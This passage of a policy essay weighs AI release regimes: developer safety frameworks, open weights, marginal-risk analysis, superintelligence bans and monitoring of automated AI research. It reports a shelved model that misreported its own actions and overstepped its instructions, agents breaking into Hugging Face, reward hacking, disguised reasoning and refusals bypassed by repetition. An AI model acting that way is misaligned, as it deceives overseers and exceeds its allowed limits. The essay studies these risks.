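- **Alignment:** Developers should clean up the training tasks and penalise reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its developers intended. They should also track how often a model realises that it is in a test, and set limits that block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, or the model may learn to disguise it.
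- **Containment:** Teams should use versions of the model from the training run to attack the isolated environments that hold it, and then close the gaps they find. They should store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring:** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI also wants staff to record their dissents before a run starts, and wants approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that carrying it all out would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

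His doubt seems justified. Most of the proposal is a list of good practices, and a safety case would have to show that those practices bring the risk below some stated level. OpenAI doesn't claim to have done this. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody designed. The guidelines also stop at reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment.

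More precise claims have followed. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examine four of them. The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke models to do so, that models have not tried it while working inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Evidence could count against any of the four, so they support a safety case better than a promise to follow best practice does.

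### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even where that could be unsafe. It had also become better at completing tasks. These results may be connected, since an agent that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through one that was put there on purpose. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen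 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes safety and alignment as involving a trade-off.

Press reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. Jain explained it to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, and Altman told CNBC that it was a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, but hopes to train the same base model further. The public learned what kind of failure had occurred but not the scores or the passing mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether an earlier model would have passed. The Wall Street Journal's report did not even name the two evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

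The episode is still good evidence that a developer will sometimes decline to release its own product. OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a strong model to sell. The reported reasons also concerned the model's conduct, which a capability threshold doesn't measure, and not whether it had crossed the High or Critical threshold.

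Safety and commercial interests favored the same decision, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. Nearly all customers would be happy with a model that could also help one user in ten million make a pathogen, so withholding that model would be a much harder test of the company's judgement.

### Thresholds that differ and change

Two companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same ability. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it could deal with the problem by other means. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He recalled in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework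 2.0* that the original Critical level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interests, which sounds like severe harm.

The wording can also be loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. A company that has promised "sufficient" safeguards has a lot of room to decide later what counts as sufficient.

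OpenAI has recently proposed common thresholds as the remedy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want all developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level. They suggest measuring this level by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of a text) along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not directly measure whether a model can find software flaws. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the levels.

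Companies accused of rewriting their own rules reply that they have to. Nobody in 2023 could have written sensible safeguards for the agents of 2026, and some revisions have made the rules stricter. For example, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and promised a broader framework. The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify letting a company relax a rule while a finished model is waiting for approval under it. A notice period, or a rule that each model must meet the standards in force when its training began, would do much to prevent that.

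California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. The fine is small compared with the cost of a leading model, and it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

### What competitors do

Some of the conditions depend on other companies. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

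Such clauses apply the test of marginal risk. A decent argument for them is that a company protects nobody by withholding what is already freely available, and loses customers to a less careful rival. But the clauses share the test's weakness, which is that a company can stay slightly safer than its worst rival even as that rival becomes steadily less safe, though OpenAI's conditions limit this.

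In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The company had also pledged to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses the chance to study the strongest models. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as keeping what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

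Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, separates what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what it will do itself. The company's own duties centre on a roadmap of planned safety work and periodic risk reports, with provisions for external review. An outsider may well learn more from a risk report than from a threshold, but a report lacks the old rule's power to stop a release.

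Anthropic's argument may be right. If so, the case for this position is weaker, because a company's own thresholds can't be relied on when competition is fiercest. This is the collective action problem that leads others to favour binding rules. Yet the pledge may matter less than it seems. Months after abandoning it, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI also paused work on its most capable models, despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Companies have therefore paused without promising to, though outsiders can't rely on them to do so.

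### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

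Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A developer can't show that residual risk is low enough for release if it has never said what level would be low enough. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a release. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

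Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. They scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic's score of 34% was for a policy that the company replaced two months later.

Better documents might not be enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, has resigned. In an October 2026 essay, he argued that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough", that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that new rules alone would not fix the culture. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its practices. Three months earlier, it had put its safety teams under an executive who also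 runs research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. It probably will, but it also means staff who might object to a launch now answer to someone with a stake in the research behind it.

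## The case for release by default

Prior approval and conditional release both hold a model back until somebody shows it is safe enough. Under release by default, the developer may release it unless somebody shows that it adds serious risk beyond what existing tools already pose. Society then deals with harm where it occurs, in mail systems, hospitals and laboratories. Supporters don't object to testing, but they disagree with the other camps about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed, which supporters of release by default would consider too weak a reason for any restriction.

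US policy on open-weight models is already close to this position. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put these models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources cited in *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Why a model's safety depends on its use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful technology that can be managed by ordinary means, like electricity or the internet. They argue that nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining it alone, because its safety depends on who uses it and for what. For example, a user who asks for a friendly email persuading an accountant to open an attachment may be a colleague with an invoice or a thief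 with a virus, and the request is the same. A developer that refuses all such requests blocks a lot of ordinary office work, while one that allows them helps some thieves. The accountant's mail system is better placed to catch the thief because it can scan the attachment and check the sender's address.

The argument for release by default is strongest for capabilities with many innocent uses. But very few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily between mammals, so a developer can infer a good deal about a user's intent from that request alone. Testing can also show that a model can't do something even with its safeguards off, in which case nobody can misuse it for that.

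In their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it rests on predicted harm, burdens companies instead of the people who do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An executive order blocking a model would do all three. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped those restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. The example favours their case because encryption mostly protects people, whereas a tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

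They also fear that restrictions would escalate. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to control open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They are less worried about voluntary tests before release, which they think could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

### Open weights and the balance of power

Meta is the most prominent American company to defend open weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) that safety comes from a balance of power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, he argues, if only one person had a superhuman hacking tool, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people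 would use it to repair their systems. He adds that defenders will usually have more computing power than criminals.

An incident from July 2026 supports him. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on closed models, which restrict cybersecurity work, hindered its defense. This is only one case, and Hugging Face has far more expertise than a typical victim.

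The balance-of-power argument is weaker for small organisations and weakest for biology. A rural hospital may have access to the same model as its attackers but nobody on staff to run it. Giving everyone a model with a virologist's expertise wouldn't make anyone immune to a new virus. Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology and urges humility because there are few precedents, though he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He also proposes that developers give the government early versions of their models during training, so that engineers can find and repair weaknesses. That is a good idea, but it works only if the government gets the model before everyone else does.

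Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a less sweeping case. Anyone can adapt an open model, whereas one company decides what a closed model may produce for all its users. Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment on the same model years later, while companies regularly retire closed models. Products that depend on a single model may all fail in the same way, and having a variety of models reduces that danger. The 25 authors, who include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, also list caveats. For example, researchers often need the training data as well as the weights, and developers of open models seldom see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

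Meta acted on its view in October 2026 when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model to date. The model can run on two desktop computers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it received extra safety training because its weights would be open, and it met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve such criteria and review whether releases meet them.

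Meta also uses thresholds, but they are hard to apply to open weights. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out a "high risk" level of ability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity when it tested an earlier model without mitigations. Meta released that model because several layers of mitigations reduced the risk. Users can remove such protections from an open model, so the test without mitigations is more informative for open models. Meta did not say in its October announcement whether its testers had tried to undo the extra training.

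### Measuring what a model adds

Supporters of release by default need a way to recognise the exceptions. Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step framework, adapted from computer security, for assessing marginal risk.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a coding model that is good at turning software updates into attacks. When a software maker repairs a flaw, an expert can compare the old and new versions to find it, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. The figures below are invented.

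1. **Threat:** Criminals use the model to attack small firms that are slow to update their accounting software.
2. **Existing risk:** Criminals already do this. They need 20 days to prepare an attack by hand, or 10 days with AI models already on sale.
3. **Existing defences:** Of the 10,000 firms that use the software, 6,000 update automatically on the first day. The other 4,000 update by hand, at a rate of 100 a day.
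4. **Marginal risk:** The new model cuts the preparation to 5 days, so more firms are still exposed when the attack is ready.
5. **Ease of defence:** The software maker could move half of the slow firms to automatic updates. The remaining 2,000 would then update at 50 a day.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions:** Criminals break into 1 in 50 of the firms still exposed when the attack is ready, and each break-in costs $50,000. The number of criminals stays the same.

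| Situation | Days to prepare an attack | Firms still exposed | Break-ins | Loss per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 2,000 | 40 | $2 million |
| AI models already on sale | 10 | 3,000 | 60 | $3 million |
| New open model | 5 | 3,500 | 70 | $3.5 million |
| New open model and more automatic updates | 5 | 1,750 | 35 | $1.75 million |

The new model adds $0.5 million per flaw to the risk if the baseline includes models already on sale, or $1.5 million if the baseline includes no AI. Better updating reduces the risk by more than either amount. Given these figures, a supporter of release by default would publish the weights and press the software maker to change its update settings.

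The weak point is the assumption that the number of criminals stays the same. If easier attacks attract three times as many criminals, who break into three times as many firms, the loss is $5.25 million even with more automatic updates. The developer can't find out whether this will happen by testing the model, because it depends on what people do after the release.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say those six studies don't establish an increased risk, though this doesn't make them wrong. Whether these results support release depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove the risk, the six studies fail to justify a restriction, but if the developer must prove safety, the studies leave the question open.

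They also applied the framework to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because such tools had existed for years and defenders used them too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, so the framework doesn't always favour release. Open image models made it much easier for non-experts to produce such pictures of a particular person, many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop, and plausible defences seemed hard to find.

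The cybersecurity assessment dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, so the assessment would need repeating. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

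### How soon others catch up

Supporters of release by default also argue that withholding a model achieves little if someone else soon publishes an equivalent, a point that Castro made against prior approval. Researchers can measure how soon equivalents appear.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one rather than come within the margin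 of error.

The true lag may be longer than four months. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it closer to eight months. However, the private tests may exaggerate the lag if outside hosting companies ran the open models badly.

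Open models' average lag across many subjects can also differ from their lag in the abilities that matter most here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) looked only at computer attacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

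AISI warned that open models might not repeat the April jumps on the same schedule. A later joint test with CAISI, its American counterpart, supports this so far. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models but remained far behind the leading American models at attacking software. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks.

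An open model that only equals last year's closed one can still add to the risk if it is cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost $85 with one of the older closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with the closed model.

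### The value of a few months

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if delay postpones a capability's wide availability by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for it. AISI calls the same interval preparation time for defenders. The two views are compatible, because the value of that time depends on how defenders use it.

Suppose defenders with early access to a model can repair 10% of the remaining weak systems each month. They will have repaired 34% after four months and 52% after seven. If they have no access to the model, or no staff to install the repairs, delaying release only postpones the attacks. The Hugging Face case suggests that access is a problem even for a skilled defender.

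A persistent lag also helps defenders more than "only a few months" suggests. If open models always trail closed ones by five months, defenders with access to closed models always have better tools than attackers who rely on open ones. By the time an open equivalent of one closed model appears, defenders have a newer model. Withholding a single model once does much less good than consistently giving defenders access first.

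A delay of a few months would rarely be long enough to produce a vaccine or to persuade every DNA supplier to check its customers. Those who would restrict biological capabilities therefore need a much longer delay, which requires other countries to cooperate. The delay would also hold up researchers who need the same model.

### Small steps and releases that nobody can undo

Small marginal risks add up quickly. If each release may raise the existing risk by up to 10%, ten releases can multiply it by about 2.6, even though each one passes the test. A developer could instead compare its model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2024, and the framework of Kapoor and colleagues allows for other baselines. But then it might have to withhold a model when equally capable ones are already free to download, which would protect nobody. No baseline solves this problem, because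 a developer deciding about its own model can't control the total risk. Someone else has to, through a limit that binds all developers or through better defences.

The claim that others will soon catch up is somewhat circular. Each open developer can point to the others to justify release, and the capability spreads because they all reason the same way. The claim is still true for any one developer, unless its model is well ahead of the next best open model. A developer in the lead sets the baseline, so it has the most reason to be careful.

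The other serious objection is that nobody can recall open weights, so a mistake about an open model is permanent. This matters most for unforeseen dangers, which Kapoor and colleagues leave out of their framework. AISI's testing suggests that a model's built-in protections won't compensate for this risk. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers could usually get past the refusal by asking again a few times.

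One partial answer is to host a model first, watch how people misuse it for several months, and then publish the weights. This would reveal common kinds of misuse, though probably not the rare attacker patient enough to wait for the weights. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of openness, in which developers share more capable models only under suitable conditions and after demonstrating safety. That seems sensible for the most capable models, but it gives up release by default, because the developer again has to show that a model is safe before sharing it.

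### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main approach to catastrophic risk to be resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Restricting models relies on a single barrier, which they point out could fail if one breakthrough made training much cheaper. A hospital that has repaired its software, by contrast, is safer against attackers using any model or none.

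Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Society responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster repair of known flaws, and rewards for people who report flaws, without restricting access to computers. Programs that search for flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years and became standard defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are still poorly defended. Resilience would require someone to pay for testing their systems and, just as importantly, for installing the repairs.

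In biology, the approach relies on the practical steps between knowing how to make a pathogen and having one. An attacker needs materials, equipment and the hands-on skill that trials with novices try to measure. Many attackers would have to order synthetic DNA, so suppliers can check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This works only if nearly all suppliers do it, including those abroad, because a customer refused by one can try another. The checks must also recognise dangerous sequences that have been altered or split across several orders. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that trusted experts try to get around such controls, so that officials learn where the gaps are.

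Disease surveillance is for when prevention fails. Health agencies can test sewage or swabs from travellers for unfamiliar genetic material, and may find an outbreak before hospitals do. They need laboratories that keep running in years without outbreaks, and a plan for responding to an alarm. Earlier detection saves lives only if protective equipment, treatments or vaccines follow quickly.

Almost everyone in the debate favours these resilience measures, including people who also want to restrict models. They disagree over whether the measures can replace restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to work together and thousands of local organisations to act, and they think the US government is bad at this sort of work. A president can more easily put pressure on five companies. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve ordinary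 government than rely on emergency powers, which is a reasonable long-term aim, but developers are releasing models now. A fair comparison would be between the restrictions a government can enforce and the defences it has already built. Release by default also moves much of the cost from the developer to the hospitals and schools that must defend themselves, and those with the weakest defences are often the least able to pay.

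## The case that some systems should not be deployed at all

Supporters of prohibition think that some systems should not be deployed, whatever today's tests show. Supporters of prior approval, conditional release and release by default disagree about who should run the tests and what to do when the results are unclear, but they would all allow a system to be released if the evidence for it was good enough. Some supporters of prohibition want it to cover autonomous weapons or AI with control over nuclear launches, but the broadest proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Supporters of these proposals fear that such a system might pursue its own aims and that nobody could stop it.

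Passing a test might not show that a system is safe enough to deploy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI causing human extinction. Suppose that a particular superintelligence has a 10% chance of being lethal, and that a test passes every safe system and catches 90% of lethal ones. A system that passes still has about a 1.1% chance of being lethal. To reduce this to 1 in a million, the yearly risk of death that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as broadly acceptable, the test could miss no more than about 1 lethal system in 110,000. Measuring such a low miss rate would require a large number of superintelligences already known to be lethal.

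The result depends heavily on the initial risk estimate. The same test is good enough for someone who puts that risk at 1 in 100,000. The 10% figure summarizes opinions and is not based on any experiment.

### Proposals for a ban

The non-profit Future of Life Institute released the best-known proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among them. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

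Test results could help meet the condition about scientific consensus, but not the one about public support. Even a system that every expert considered safe would have to wait for the public to agree. The statement leaves open who would decide whether either condition holds. Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research group NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though many of them may not want a ban.

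Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an agreement that describes how a ban could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the training of new systems. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from training a dangerous system because, once one exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it.

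Members of the coalition would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations. They would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, by comparison, would have applied only above 10^26. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

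The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting such research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Such monitoring may be feasible, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

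Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national ban on superintelligence in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that other advanced development would pause until a new federal department has written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Current models arguably do that already, and a permanent ban on them would be much harder to defend than a ban on machines far beyond human ability.

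### Slowing down and stopping

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI to advance more slowly but opposes a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He believes that current models are good subjects for study, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

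In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He instead asked for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without people. OpenAI's Altman has likewise said that "pacing" does not mean "stopping", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

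Someone who favours pacing expects the safety work to succeed and wants to give it time, while someone who favours a ban wants proof of success before anyone continues. They might agree on what to do for the next two years, but would disagree after that if the work had not produced convincing results. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good practice plus moderate caution will be enough, and considers even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

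Altman and Brockman came closer to supporting a ban on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned, with exactly the aims its developers intended. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. Taken literally, that is a ban on deployment until developers meet this condition. OpenAI's disagreement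 with the signatories of the statement is mostly about who decides when developers have met it, and whether they may keep building in the meantime.

### When nobody can check the reasoning

Part of the argument about superintelligence applies to any system that replaces human reasoning. Testers can try a system in only a small sample of the situations it will meet. Bridges can't be tested under every load either, but an engineer can explain why one will hold under a load that nobody has tried. If a system's reasoning is too long, fast or strange for anyone to follow, nobody can explain how it will behave in untested situations, and people have to hope that it keeps behaving as it has so far.

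That might be enough for a decision they could reverse. But an organisation that hands work to an AI system stops training people to do it, and the employees who know how eventually retire. Ten years later, if the organisation switched the system off, nobody could do the work. If someone then found a serious fault, the organisation might have to keep the system running anyway. Supporters of prohibition conclude that if people cannot verify that a system is safe, they should refuse it before anyone relies on it.

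There is some evidence for both halves of the argument. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Researchers can now read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman expects this to become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down. The doctors who became worse at spotting tumours unaided after they got AI support are an early example of dependence. Dependence alone isn't a reason for a ban, though. No modern city could do without electricity, but engineers understand the grid well enough to repair it.

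*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Each replacement may make sense for the company or ministry involved, and those that refuse fall behind competitors. The changes can also reinforce one another, for example if companies with few human employees use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

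No test of a single model would reveal this danger, because it comes from the sum of many deployments. It is therefore a poor argument for banning any particular model, but a better one for limiting how many decisions people hand over to AI. The danger is also largely theoretical. Retired people do little paid work but still have a lot of political power because they vote, so institutions can serve people whose labour they don't need. A supporter of the argument could reply that votes matter only as long as officials, judges and soldiers respect them, and that AI could replace those people too.

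### How much AI research is automated

A loss of human checking would matter most in AI research, because a mistake there could spread to every later model. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how far AI had replaced people in this work, using a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

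Anthropic's monitoring figures are more direct evidence of whether people still check the work. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined each action before the agent carried it out, and in August it blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. So apart from whoever supervises each task, people see about 1 in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. This may be adequate if the monitors are good, but it makes safety depend on software checking other software.

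In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies measured themselves, and both sell the products that the figures make look good. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in this and the lack of a standard method. The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how important that work is, and companies probably hand over routine tasks first.

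Other evidence suggests that people are still needed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that at OpenAI, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully required human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that an agent can do the work of research without reaching conclusions an expert would accept. People therefore still have to judge the results. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, though, the share of work that AI leads can grow from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so there may not be long to decide which of those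 judgments people should keep making.

### A diagnosis that nobody can follow

Suppose doctors detect 900 of every 1,000 cases of a certain cancer and an AI system detects 960, but nobody can follow the system's reasoning. A rule against any system whose reasoning people can't check would leave 60 more of every 1,000 patients without an early diagnosis, which seems clearly wrong.

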